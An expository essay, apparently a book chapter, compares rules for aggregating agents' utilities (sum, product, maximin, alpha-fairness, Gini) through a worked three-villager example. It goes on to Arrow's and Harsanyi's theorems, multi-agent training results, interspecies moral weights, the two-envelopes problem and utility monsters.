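The product responds to proportional changes in utility. Switching from X to Y reduces A's utility by 44 per cent, but it triples B's and raises C's by two thirds, so the product rises. Switching from Y to Z reduces A's remaining utility by four fifths, and B and C gain too little to offset this, so the product falls. This rule works only if every utility is positive. If two agents are at −10 and a third is at 1, the product is 100, a positive score even though two of the three agents are badly off.

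Maximin ranks policies only by the utility of the worst-off agent. A fourth policy that gave the villagers 90, 90 and 6 would rank below Z, whose worst-off villager gets 7.

A fourth kind of rule gives priority to the worse off without ignoring everyone else. The designer bends each utility through a curve before adding, so that an extra unit counts for more when it goes to an agent who has little. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a curve that engineers developed for sharing out network capacity:

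$$W_\alpha = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}, \qquad W_1 = \sum_i \ln u_i$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the plain sum. When $\alpha$ is 1, it is the sum of logarithms, which ranks policies in the same order as the product. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. In the village, X ranks first when $\alpha$ is below about 0.66, Y from there to about 1.68, and Z above that. A designer who chose 0.5 as a compromise would get X, the same policy that the plain sum selects.

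*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another way to give priority, the generalized Gini function. It ranks the agents from worst off to best off and gives the largest weight to the worst off. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the village's scores are 11.1 for X, 9.8 for Y and 7.9 for Z. With weights of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, they are 6.65, 7.5 and 7.65, so Z scores highest. Because the weights depend on rank, an agent's weight changes when another agent overtakes it.

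The village is an unusually awkward case. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests that puts language models into two-player games, found that the sum, the product and maximin agreed on the best outcome in 90 per cent of its scenarios. All the exceptions came from Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The sum is often the same whether one driver swerves or both do, while the product and maximin select the outcome where both swerve.

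Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum of benefits with their product on several sets of data. When they drew the benefits to three groups at random from 1 to 101, the two rules gave different answers in 17 per cent of cases. When the only possible benefits were 1, 51 and 101, the rate fell to 0.8 per cent. In two existing collections of moral judgments, the rates were 15 and 0.7 per cent. Since the rate depends so heavily on the numbers used, it is safest to apply all the rules and check whether their answers differ.

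### Arrow's theorem

A designer who distrusts the sizes of the utilities might use only the rankings. A ranks the policies X, Y, Z, while B and C both rank them Z, Y, X, so a majority prefers Z to either alternative. But majority voting can fail because the majority's preferences can form a cycle. If B's ranking were Y, Z, X and C's were Z, X, Y, two of the three villagers would prefer X to Y, two would prefer Y to Z, and two would prefer Z to X.

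Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with at least three policies and at least two agents, every rule for combining individual rankings, not only majority voting, fails at least one of four conditions. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a complete social ranking without circles. If every agent prefers one policy to another, the social ranking must place it higher. The social ranking of two policies may depend only on how the agents rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, no agent may be a dictator, whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows.

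For example, a designer could avoid circles by awarding points for places. With three policies, each villager gives 2 points to its favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, so Z has 4 points, Y has 3 and X has 2. If somebody proposes two more policies, which A ranks between Y and Z and which B and C rank last, the points run from 4 down to 0, and Y has 9 while Z has 8. Y now ranks above Z although no villager has changed its mind about them, so the points system violates independence.

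The theorem is a problem because rankings leave out most of what a designer would like to weigh. In the original table, A loses 80 units when the village switches from X to Z, while B gains 7. If A lost 1 unit and B gained 50, the rankings would be the same, so any rule that used only rankings would have to treat the two villages alike. List (2002) explains in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* that Arrow's theorem no longer applies once the utilities of different agents are comparable.

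Measuring each agent separately on an interval scale is not enough. Independence allows society to consider only two policies at a time, and if every agent has its own arbitrary unit and zero, only the order of its two utilities is meaningful. For example, the designer can divide A's utilities of 90 for X and 10 for Z by 80 and add 0.875 to get 2 and 1. Range normalisation avoids this problem by giving up independence, which is why adding the disastrous policy W could reverse the village's ranking.

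### What may be compared, and which rule follows

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, set out the alternatives for engineers who share out water or road space. They draw on results by Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts. The comparisons that the designer can justify determine which rescalings are harmless, meaning that they change the numbers without changing any information the designer is entitled to use. A suitable rule must give the same ranking before and after every harmless rescaling. If the rule must also respect unanimous preferences and independence, few candidates remain:

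| What the designer can compare | Harmless rescalings | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who is better off, but not by how much | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Maximin |
| Nothing between agents | A separate unit and zero for each agent | None, apart from dictatorship |
| Each agent's distance from a meaningful zero, in proportional terms | A separate unit for each agent, with the zero fixed | Product |
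| Gains and losses, but not who is better off | One shared unit, with a separate zero for each agent | Sum |
| Gains, losses and who is better off | One shared unit and one shared zero | Average, with an adjustment for inequality |

The first row also needs a mild fairness condition, because a rule based only on the best-off agent's utility would be unaffected by the same rescalings. Unless the designer requires that swapping two agents' names make no difference, the sum and the product may also give agents unequal weights, which the next section discusses.

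Rescaling the village shows how the rules differ:

| Change to the village table | Sum | Product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | Y | Z |
| Divide A's utilities by 10 | Z | Y | Y |
| Add 100 to A's utilities | X | Z | Z |
| Take the logarithm of everyone's utilities | Y | Y | Z |

Dividing A's utilities by 10 divides every policy's product by 10, so Y still has the highest product, with 150 against 54 for X and 63 for Z. But A's utility under Z is now 1, which makes A the worst-off villager there, and maximin switches to Y. Adding 100 to A's original utilities doesn't change which policy has the highest sum, but the products become 1,140 for X, 4,500 for Y and 6,930 for Z. Z now has the highest product because A's losses are small in proportion to its total. Maximin is unaffected by this addition only because A was not the worst-off villager under any policy. Subtracting 9 from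 A's utilities would have changed maximin's choice to Y.

A designer who can compare everything has the widest choice of rules. One rule adds the lowest utility, with weight $\gamma$, to the average utility, with weight $1-\gamma$. In the village, X scores highest under this rule when $\gamma$ is below about 0.79, Y between 0.79 and 0.85, and Z above that. More information about the agents does not determine how much equality matters, and here it leaves the designer with more to decide.

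The same reasoning limits what a designer can report about the scores. By the sums, moving from Z to X improves the village by 69 and moving from Z to Y improves it by 35, so the first improvement is about twice as large. Adding 100 to A's utilities doesn't change that comparison. It would be wrong to report that X is 3.7 times as good as Z, because the same addition would reduce the ratio to 1.5. With the product, rescaling A's utilities preserves ratios but not differences. Dividing them by 10 leaves Y's product about 2.8 times X's, but reduces the difference between the products from 960 to 96.

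### Where the product gets its zero

Multiplying utilities requires no common unit, so it is attractive when agents differ in ways nobody can measure. Shilov and colleagues apply it to farmers who share a water supply. A unit of water may be worth far more to one farmer than to another, and the regulator cannot tell by how much. Suppose two farmers have water rights of 1 and 3, there are 100 units of water, and each farmer's gain is proportional to the water received. If the regulator raises each farmer's gain to the power of that farmer's rights and multiplies the results, the product is highest when the farmers receive 25 and 75 units, whatever a unit is worth to either of them. Many regulators already divide water this way. Maximizing a plain sum would give all the water to whichever farmer gained more from each unit.

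However, the regulator still needs a zero point for utility, which here is having no water. More generally, Shilov and colleagues measure each agent's gain relative to a fixed benchmark outcome. For traffic, they suggest the flow that would arise without control. They also have to weaken the independence condition, because the ranking of two outcomes now depends on the benchmark too.

The benchmark can determine which option wins. If every villager would have a utility of 0 without an agreement, Y has the highest product, and A gets 50. If A would instead have −100 and the others 0, A's gains become 190, 150 and 110, so Z has the highest product, and A gets only 10. Giving A a worse result because it started in a worse position makes sense in a model of bargaining, where an agent that would do very badly without an agreement will accept almost anything, but it is a strange way to treat an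 agent the designer wants to protect.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

If the designer's table justifies several rules, a different kind of argument may favour one of them. John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in 1955. He assumed that each agent's preferences between gambles, and society's, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two gambles if every agent is. He deduced from these assumptions that society's utility is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, plus a constant.

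The reasoning has three steps. First, if two gambles give every agent the same expected utility, every agent is indifferent between them, so society must be too. Society's score can therefore depend only on the agents' expected utilities. Second, when a coin, fair or biased, decides between two outcomes, each agent's expected utility is an average of its utilities for those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Society's expected utility is the same weighted average of society's scores, so applying society's formula to the agents' averaged utilities must give the same result as averaging its scores for the two outcomes. Third, only weighted sums plus a constant have this property. If society must also prefer any change that benefits some agents and harms none, all the weights are positive.

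Ranking gambles by the expected product of the agents' utilities can favor an option that every agent likes less. Suppose one outcome gives two agents utilities of 9 and 1, a second gives them 1 and 9, and a third gives them 4 each. A coin toss between the first two outcomes has an expected utility of 5 for each agent, so both prefer it to the third outcome. But the product is 9 for each of the first two outcomes and 16 for the third, so the toss has an expected product of only 9 and the third outcome ranks higher.

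Society could instead multiply the expected utilities, which gives the toss the highest score, 5 × 5 = 25. It would then prefer tossing a coin between two outcomes to having either one for certain, even though it considers them equally good. This violates the independence condition on gambles. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a society could reasonably have this preference, because the toss gives both agents a fair chance. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists his paper among the first in a long dispute over what Harsanyi's theorem implies for equity. Diamond's argument is hard to dismiss, but it matters less to a designer who scores only the final outcomes, because the toss still leaves one agent with 9 and the other with 1.

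The theorem does not supply the weights, so a designer who accepts it still needs a way to weigh one agent's utility against another's. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the weights must be the same in every state of the world, and that the theorem fails when agents assign different probabilities to the same events. Suppose two agents each stake 5 units on whether the sugar in a cell will grow back by tomorrow. One thinks the chance is 80 per cent and bets on it, and the other thinks it is 20 per cent and bets against it. Each expects to gain 3 units, so both want the bet, but one will win exactly what the other loses. Agents in Sugarscape see different parts of the grid, so they could easily disagree in this way.

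*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if society violates Harsanyi's unanimity condition only slightly, its score stays close to a weighted sum of individual utilities.

### Whether Harsanyi's numbers measure welfare

Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem may have little to do with utilitarianism, and the economist John Weymark developed the objection. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but the theorem adds up numbers that von Neumann and Morgenstern designed to represent choices between gambles, and those choices reflect caution as well as welfare.

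For example, suppose welfare can be measured independently, and two cautious agents' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are the square roots of their welfare. One policy gives them welfare of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. A utilitarian prefers the first policy because its total welfare is 100, compared with 72 for the second. But the square roots add up to 10 for the first and 12 for the second, so an equally weighted version of Harsanyi's sum favours the second. In terms of welfare, his theorem would then support a priority rule with an $\alpha$ of 0.5.

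The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) defends Harsanyi in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. She argues that words such as "well-being" do not refer to one precise quantity that people could compare with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. If she is right, it makes no sense to ask whether utility is really the square root of well-being, and Harsanyi has done as much for utilitarianism as anyone could coherently demand.

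In another reply, *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility that he and Sen overlooked, but does not think this feature gives their proposal enough normative support.

*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) uses a second kind of utility, which the mathematician Franz Alt based on comparisons between changes. For example, an agent might judge that going from Z to Y is a bigger improvement than going from Y to X. The paper proves that in a setting where Harsanyi's theorem and a similar theorem for Alt's utility both hold, the two kinds of utility coincide. This may seem to support Harsanyi, since Alt's utility seems closer to strength of feeling, but the result depends on one of Harsanyi's assumptions being much stronger than it appears,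 so someone who doubts the conclusion can reject that assumption.

Greaves's reply depends on there being no independent measure of welfare, and a simulation may contain one. If a designer has defined an agent's happiness as the number of timesteps it can survive, that number is a precise measure to compare with the agent's choices between gambles. An agent that chooses a certain 36 timesteps over an even chance of 100 or none is cautious by that measure, and Sen's objection applies in full. The objection also applies to utilities fitted to the choices of language models. Models from different developers differ in how much they avoid risk, so the sum of their fitted utilities would partly reflect differences in caution.

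### The outvoted agents

Adding up utilities can also be objectionable when they do measure welfare, because a sum ignores how welfare is distributed among agents. Kremer-Herman and colleagues met this problem in Sugarscape. When an action would kill an agent, the sum includes that agent's unhappiness and everyone else's happiness. The researchers describe this as a democratic process in which doomed agents protest loudly but may still be "drowned out" by the others' happiness. Some doomed agents give up their lives and pass on their wealth.

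The utilitarian societies had slightly more deaths per head than the others, where few agents died after an initial period of mass death. But the utilitarian agents who died had lived far longer on average. Kremer-Herman and colleagues concede that the outvoting is unsettling and a key criticism of the theory, but reply that they set out to test ethical theories as their proponents stated them.

In their account, the happiness of the others is overwhelming, which might suggest that an agent dies only for some great benefit. The arithmetic does not require one. Suppose an action lowers one agent's utility from 49 to 0, which means death, and raises each of many others from 100 to 101. The number of beneficiaries at which the death improves the score depends on the rule:

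| Rule | Beneficiaries needed |
|---|---|
| Sum | 50 |
| Sum of square roots | 141 |
| Product after adding 5 to every utility | 252 |
| Product | No number is enough |
| Maximin | No number is enough |

The square roots give priority to the worse off, but large enough gains to others can still outweigh a death. The product and maximin rule this out, since a single zero brings the whole score to zero. This causes a problem when agents regularly die. If a population of 250 holds steady and nobody lives longer than 100 timesteps, an average of at least 2.5 agents die per timestep. If the dead remain in the calculation with a utility of 0, every policy scores zero under both rules, whether it kills three agents or thirty. A designer could break ties under maximin by comparing the second-worst-off agents, then the third, and so on. Adding a constant to every utility keeps the product above zero,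 but as the table shows, it also allows large enough gains to others to outweigh a death again.

### Diminishing returns

Utilitarians can answer the criticism that they ignore distribution by pointing out that an extra unit of sugar usually does more good for an agent that has little of it, so adding up happiness already favours sharing. If happiness is the logarithm of an agent's sugar, for example, ten more units add about seven times as much happiness for an agent with 10 units as for one with 100. In the Sugarscape experiments, utilitarian agents sometimes collected less sugar, either to keep a neighbour from starving or because they needed less.

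This reply implies that the difference between the sum and the product depends partly on how utility is described. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. If happiness is the logarithm of sugar, a designer who multiplies the agents' stores of sugar will always make the same choice as one who adds up their happiness.

However, a designer can discount for diminishing returns only once. If the villagers' utilities are amounts of sugar, a utilitarian can say that A's 90 overstates how much better off A is. If the utilities measure happiness, they already include that discount, and X has the highest total even though B and C have almost nothing.

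The reply also fails when some agents turn resources into happiness more efficiently than others. Suppose two agents share 10 units of sugar, one burns 1 unit per timestep and the other burns 4, and happiness is the square root of the time an agent can survive. Returns diminish for both agents, yet the sum is highest when the slow burner gets 8 units and survives for 8 timesteps, while the fast burner gets 2 units and survives for half a timestep. The agent that needs more food gets less because the same amount of sugar gives it less happiness. Maximin would give 2 units to the slow burner and 8 to the fast one, so each would survive for 2 timesteps.

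Finally, returns do not always diminish. If two agents each need 4 units of a resource to reach the next timestep and only 4 are available, an equal split kills both. Maximizing the sum of lives saved means giving all 4 units to one agent, and in this case the equal split seems hard to defend.

### What people and language models choose

Moore and colleagues also tested which rule matches people's intuitions. They told American adults that a health department was considering three proposals that would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts, and asked them to pick the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits for an appointment, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or extra years of life. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, and another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal has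 the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

Some participants saw charts. One kind showed the sum as an area, and the other showed the product as a volume. When the two rules disagreed, participants answered as follows:

| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
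| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

The preference for the product was strongest among people who saw only the area chart, even though that chart should have favoured the sum. People also preferred the product to maximin and to a version of the sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. The results from participants who saw no charts are less reliable, because when the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of them chose it, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

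The word "compromise" may also have increased support for the product, because it suggests that every group should get something. Participants might have answered differently if asked which proposal does the most good. The results are therefore good evidence of what people consider a fair settlement, but weaker evidence of what they would want a society to maximise.

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to several language models. The choices of GPT-4, the best performer, favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people's did. But in the scenarios built from benefits of 1, 51 and 101, when both rules gave the same answer, GPT-4 usually did no better than chance at picking it. Smaller models were closer to guessing throughout. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models would choose.

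### Training the same society under different rules

The rule can also shape behaviour if the designer trains the agents to maximise the combined utility. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, compared the sum and the product in Clean Up, a game in which seven agents earn reward by eating apples. The apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning. All the agents learned to maximise the total reward in one version and the sum of the logarithms of their expected rewards in the other, which is equivalent to maximising the product of those expected rewards.

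| | Trained on the sum | Trained on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Apples eaten per episode | About 40 | About 120 |
| Gini index (0 is perfectly equal) | Near 0.8 | Low |
| Who harvested | Two agents | All seven, in similar amounts |

The society trained to maximise the total ended up with a third of the total. Xu and colleagues blame the learning signal. The sum is not at fault as a standard, because perfectly trained agents would by definition reach the highest total possible. But an agent trained on the sum receives reward whenever anyone eats an apple, whether or not it helped, so it struggles to learn which of its actions were useful. Training on the product divides each agent's contribution by the amount that agent expects to receive. An extra apple counts for half a unit if its eater expects 2 apples and a fiftieth if it expects 50. Successful agents therefore add less noise to everyone's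 learning, and the group has more reason to explore when an agent is getting few apples.

The second study by Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues supports this explanation. It used stronger learning methods, in which the agents update one after another and each takes account of the earlier updates. In Clean Up, agents trained with these methods on the fairer objectives ate only slightly more apples than those trained on the sum, though their outcomes were still more equal. Agents were harder to train on objectives closer to maximin. When $\alpha$ was above 1, the agents with the lowest rewards dominated the learning signal, and if they got stuck, training became unstable for everyone. A designer may therefore have good reason to train agents on one rule and judge the resulting society by another.

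*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) shows how much the judging rule matters even after training. It trained many kinds of learner in a five-agent version of Clean Up, then picked the best by each rule. One rule was total harvest, and another was Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' utilities. The learner with the highest total harvested 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare score of 65, while the learner with the highest Nash welfare harvested 1,353 apples and scored 270. The second learner's harvest was less than 4 per cent smaller but far more evenly divided.

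In another game, Commons Harvest, the same rule did worse. It selected settings that made the agents equal by cutting their harvest to the level of ordinary learners without any social motive. Nash welfare also failed to guarantee that everyone ate. The researchers had added 5 to each agent's return before multiplying, and one of the settings the rule selected in Clean Up left an agent with no apples. They concluded that neither the total nor the product is enough alone, so they report both, along with the return of the worst-off agent.

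## Giving agents numerical moral weights

In the village totals so far, A, B and C have each had a weight of 1. A designer may want to change these weights, perhaps because a language model plays A while B is a few lines of code. Suppose the designer uses range normalisation, so each villager's utilities run from 0 to 1, and then raises only A's weight. Policy Z has the highest total until A's weight reaches about 1.86, Y has the highest from there to about 2.14, and X has the highest above that.

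Multiplying an agent's utilities by a weight works as intended only when the rule adds utilities. When the rule multiplies them, the weight scales every policy's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The designer has to raise each agent's utility to the power of its weight instead, as the regulator did with the farmers' water rights. Under maximin, a low weight can even help the agent it was meant to discount. For example, dividing A's original utilities by 10 changes the choice from Z to Y, which A prefers.

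### Three meanings of one number

A weight can express whether an agent counts at all, how much welfare it is capable of, or how much each unit of its welfare matters. For a designer who adds up expected welfare, the three combine into one multiplier:

$$w = p \times r \times m$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent has any welfare, $r$ is the distance between its best and worst states compared with some reference agent's, and $m$ is the importance of one unit of its welfare. Three very different agents can end up with the same weight:

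| | $p$ | $r$ | $m$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably feels nothing | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Feels everything faintly | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Feels everything fully, but the designer discounts it | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If new evidence showed that all three agents have welfare, the first agent's weight would rise to 1 and the others would stay at 0.25. If a fire caused each agent the worst pain it could feel, the second would be in mild pain and the third in agony. A designer who recorded only the weight of 0.25 could not tell the three agents apart.

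Using a single moral weight for each agent also makes it easy to count a difference twice. Suppose A's utilities run from 0 to 100 and B's from 0 to 25 on a common scale. These ranges already reflect B's smaller capacity, so a weight of 0.25 would count it again and shrink B's range to 6.25. A weight for capacity is appropriate only when the scores give every agent the same range.

Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* compares welfare to water and individuals to buckets of different sizes. It assumes unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, so $m$ in the formula is always 1. An individual's weight is then its capacity for welfare, which is its welfare range ($r$) multiplied by its lifespan.

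A designer can also count lifespan twice. An animal with half a human's welfare range and a life of 10 years instead of 80 has 1/16 of a human's lifetime capacity for welfare. But a simulation that adds up happiness at every timestep already includes fewer terms for a shorter life. The designer should therefore use a weight of 0.5, because a weight of 1/16 would reduce the animal's share to 1/128 of a human's.

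### Estimating weights across species

The most detailed attempt to estimate such weights concerns farmed animals. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, searched the scientific literature on 11 species for more than 90 traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel. Nobody can measure that intensity directly, so the organisation started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for. Pleasure and pain may mark information as important, let an animal compare different options on a single scale, or help it learn. Each theory suggests traits to look for, such as parental care or reversal learning, the ability to switch to a new response when the old one stops being rewarded.

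The researchers built several models that turn these traits into a welfare range, with a human's set at 1, and combined the models by running many random simulations. They then adjusted the results for the chance that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do, using the speed at which a flickering light appears steady to each species. Finally, they adjusted for the probability that the species feels anything. These are some of the results:

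| Species | Median | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The upper figure for chickens is more than 400 times the lower one. Each figure already includes a probability of sentience, along with a welfare range and a speed of experience, so a reader who halves the median of 0.332 because they doubt that chickens feel anything counts that doubt twice. The median compares the intensity of feelings at a moment and leaves out how long each animal lives, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person.

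Some of the differences probably reflect how much scientists have studied each species. The project treated missing evidence as a reason for a lower score, and Rethink Priorities suspects that this largely explains why carp and salmon score below pigs and chickens. The researchers found it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but they left the result alone because they had no principled way to correct it. They call the estimates placeholders. Fischer describes the main result more loosely in *New Open Access Book*, writing that many farmed animals can probably have pains "that aren't that much less intense" than human ones.

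The estimates also assume hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that another theory of welfare would probably change the differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. That is modest when deciding whether chickens matter, but in the village, changing A's weight by a factor of ten can change the verdict from Z to X.

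Even if people agree on an agent's moral weight, they must also decide where zero lies on the welfare scale before they can convert the agent's gains into human terms. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with a chicken whose welfare range is a tenth of a human's. The chicken moves from a cage, where it is half as badly off as it could be, to a barn, where it is a quarter as badly off as it could be. If human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and the chicken's from −5 to 5, the chicken goes from −2.5 to −1.25, a gain of 1.25 units. A year of healthy human life is worth 50 units on that scale, so the gain equals 0.025 of a healthy year. If human welfare runs from 0 to 100 instead, a healthy year is worth 100 units and the same gain equals 0.0125 of a year. Rethink Priorities has published both answers, which differ only because the human zero is in a different place.

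### Agents made of code

The traits are evidence about animals because animals share ancestors, nervous systems and ways of staying alive with us. Simulated agents share none of these, but they could pass some of the tests. Sugarscape agents leave sugar to their children, and a learning agent that gives up on an empty food cell and finds the new one shows a form of reversal learning, but a programmer could write either behaviour in an afternoon. For this reason, *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights*, an essay by a member of the Rethink Priorities team, warns against simply extending the project's method to non-biological systems.

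Rough comparisons might still be possible. If a policy would put one agent close to its worst possible state and barely inconvenience another, a designer may be able to judge the policy without an exact ratio of their capacities for welfare. The task is also easier if welfare consists of satisfied preferences, because a program may store its agents' preferences explicitly. Unlike ants, artificial agents may one day be able to describe their own states, although Martorell and Bianchi's results are a reason to distrust current models' descriptions. But if the states of artificial agents differ in kind from ours, there may be no ratio to estimate.

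### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose the designer considers two views about villager B equally likely. On one, a unit of B's welfare is worth 0.1 units of A's, and on the other it is worth 10. With A's welfare as the unit, B's expected weight is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.05. With B's welfare as the unit, A's weight is either 10 or 0.1, so its expected value is also 5.05, and each villager seems to be worth about five times as much as the other.

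The puzzle takes its name from an older one about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. Whichever envelope you pick, the other seems to be worth 1.25 times as much on average. The mistake is to treat "the amount in my envelope" as a fixed unit when it stands for a larger sum in one case and a smaller sum in the other. With the villagers, the ratios alone do not settle the expected weights, because they fit several different assumptions about the amounts:

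| Assumption | Expected weight of A | Expected weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| A is always 1, and B is 0.1 or 10 | 1 | 5.05 |
| B is always 1, and A is 10 or 0.1 | 5.05 | 1 |
| A is 10 and B is 1, or the reverse | 5.5 | 5.5 |

In *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that the two envelopes problem can be solved for some kinds of uncertainty but not for others. He imagines a choice between sparing one human or two elephants from pain, and supposes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. Sparing the elephants is twice as good if everyone counts equally, but half as good if moral weight is proportional to neuron count. Averaging the two views in human units favours the elephants by 1.25 to 1, while averaging them in elephant units favours the human by the same margin.

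The designer can avoid this problem if the uncertainty is factual. Suppose welfare is the rate at which certain neurons fire, scientists have measured the human rate as 1, and the rate for the two elephants together is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The expected rate for the elephants is 1.25, and there is no competing calculation because the human rate is fixed. If the uncertainty is moral, each view has its own scale. Multiplying all the numbers of the neuron-counting view by 1,000 leaves its rankings unchanged, but the average across the two views is then higher for the human (500.5) than for the elephants (251). Comparing moral theories therefore raises the same problem as comparing utility between people.

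The Rethink Priorities team's essay replies that the project's uncertainty is factual, because the project assumes one moral theory, hedonism, and leaves open only how brains and behaviour relate to feelings. The project also sets human welfare at 1, whatever turns out to be true about neurons, because people know from experience how much a pricked finger hurts. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* defends the same choice and extends it to aliens and artificial systems, arguing that people understand every other creature's suffering by comparison with their own.

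A reader's comment below *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* imagines that a human and an alien each have a friend adrift in space, and they can rescue only one. For simplicity, they agree that worth is proportional to the number of neurons. The human thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the alien has as many neurons as a human, a 25 per cent chance that it has a tenth as many and a 25 per cent chance that it has ten times as many. The alien's expected neuron count is therefore 3.025 times a human's, so the human tries to save the alien's friend. The alien reasons the same way and tries to save the human's. Defenders of the human unit answer that the two have different evidence, since each knows only its own kind of experience. This makes their disagreement less strange, but it does not help a third party choose between them.

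The designer of the village is such a third party, with no inside experience of being villager A or B. How fast B burns sugar is a factual question, and a designer who doesn't yet know the answer can still use timesteps of survival as a fixed unit for everyone's welfare. But if the designer has read the whole program and is still unsure whether to count sugar or survival, no further fact about the villagers will settle which unit to use. Comparing A and B separately with a human would give them a common unit, but it would require two difficult comparisons across materials instead of one.

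Tomasik, in his essay on Reducing Suffering, prefers an imaginary parliament in which each moral view has seats and the factions bargain over resources. This works well for money that can be split, but less well for a village that must adopt a single policy. Avoiding comparisons between theories also has drawbacks. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that someone who always follows the theory they find most likely can make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory they take seriously. Several other rules that avoid such comparisons, including one based on variance normalisation, have the same problem.

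### Utility monsters

A weight for capacity has no natural upper limit. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that a utilitarian society might have to sacrifice everyone to a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from each sacrifice than the others lose. Suppose the three villagers share 100 units of sugar, and A gets 10 units of happiness from each while B and C get 1. Total happiness is highest when A gets all the sugar. Diminishing returns change this only slightly. If happiness is the square root of an agent's sugar, multiplied by 10 for A and by 1 for the others, the highest total still gives A about 98 of the 100 units.

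Range normalisation removes the utility monster by giving every villager's utility the same range. If having all the sugar counts as 1 for each villager and having none counts as 0, the square-root formula is the same for everyone and an equal division is best. The calculation then ignores A's greater capacity, whether or not it is real. Giving A a capacity weight of 10 restores the difference, and A gets 98 units again.

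Derek Parfit replied to Nozick that nobody can imagine a life millions of times better than an ordinary one. That is a reasonable ground for distrusting our intuitions about a being with such a life, but it matters less when capacities can be engineered. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the world with digital minds*, consider artificial minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources. *Super-beneficiaries* quotes their definition of such a mind as "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". Such a mind might run far faster than a brain, and developers could produce new minds much faster than humans reproduce.

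*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that non-utilitarians face the problem too, because a state that never violates anyone's rights may still have to decide who has the stronger claim to public aid or scarce resources, and most reasonable views give some weight to who would benefit more.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the argument runs two cases together. One mind may outweigh a human because it gets more welfare from the same resources, or a large number of ordinary minds may outweigh humans together. The distinction matters because a designer who caps every agent's range has blocked the first case but not the second. In the range-normalised village, no copy of A counts for more than B or C, and yet copying A changes the winner:

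| Number of A's | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 2 | Z |
| 2 | 2 | 2.07 | 2 | Y |
| 3 | 3 | 2.57 | 2 | X |

Changing the rule for combining utilities may not help. Multiplying the original utilities ranks Y highest with one or two A's, but three A's give X a product of 4,374,000, compared with 3,750,000 for Y. Maximin always ranks Z highest because adding another copy of an agent never changes the lowest utility.

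### What counts as one agent

If a program can create a second A in an instant, anyone who wants policy X can easily get it. The designer could prevent this by making all the copies of A share a total weight of 1. Two copies would then count for half each, and Z would win again. But A would matter half as much as before merely because another agent resembled it, and if the copies went on to live different lives, there would be less reason to treat them as one.

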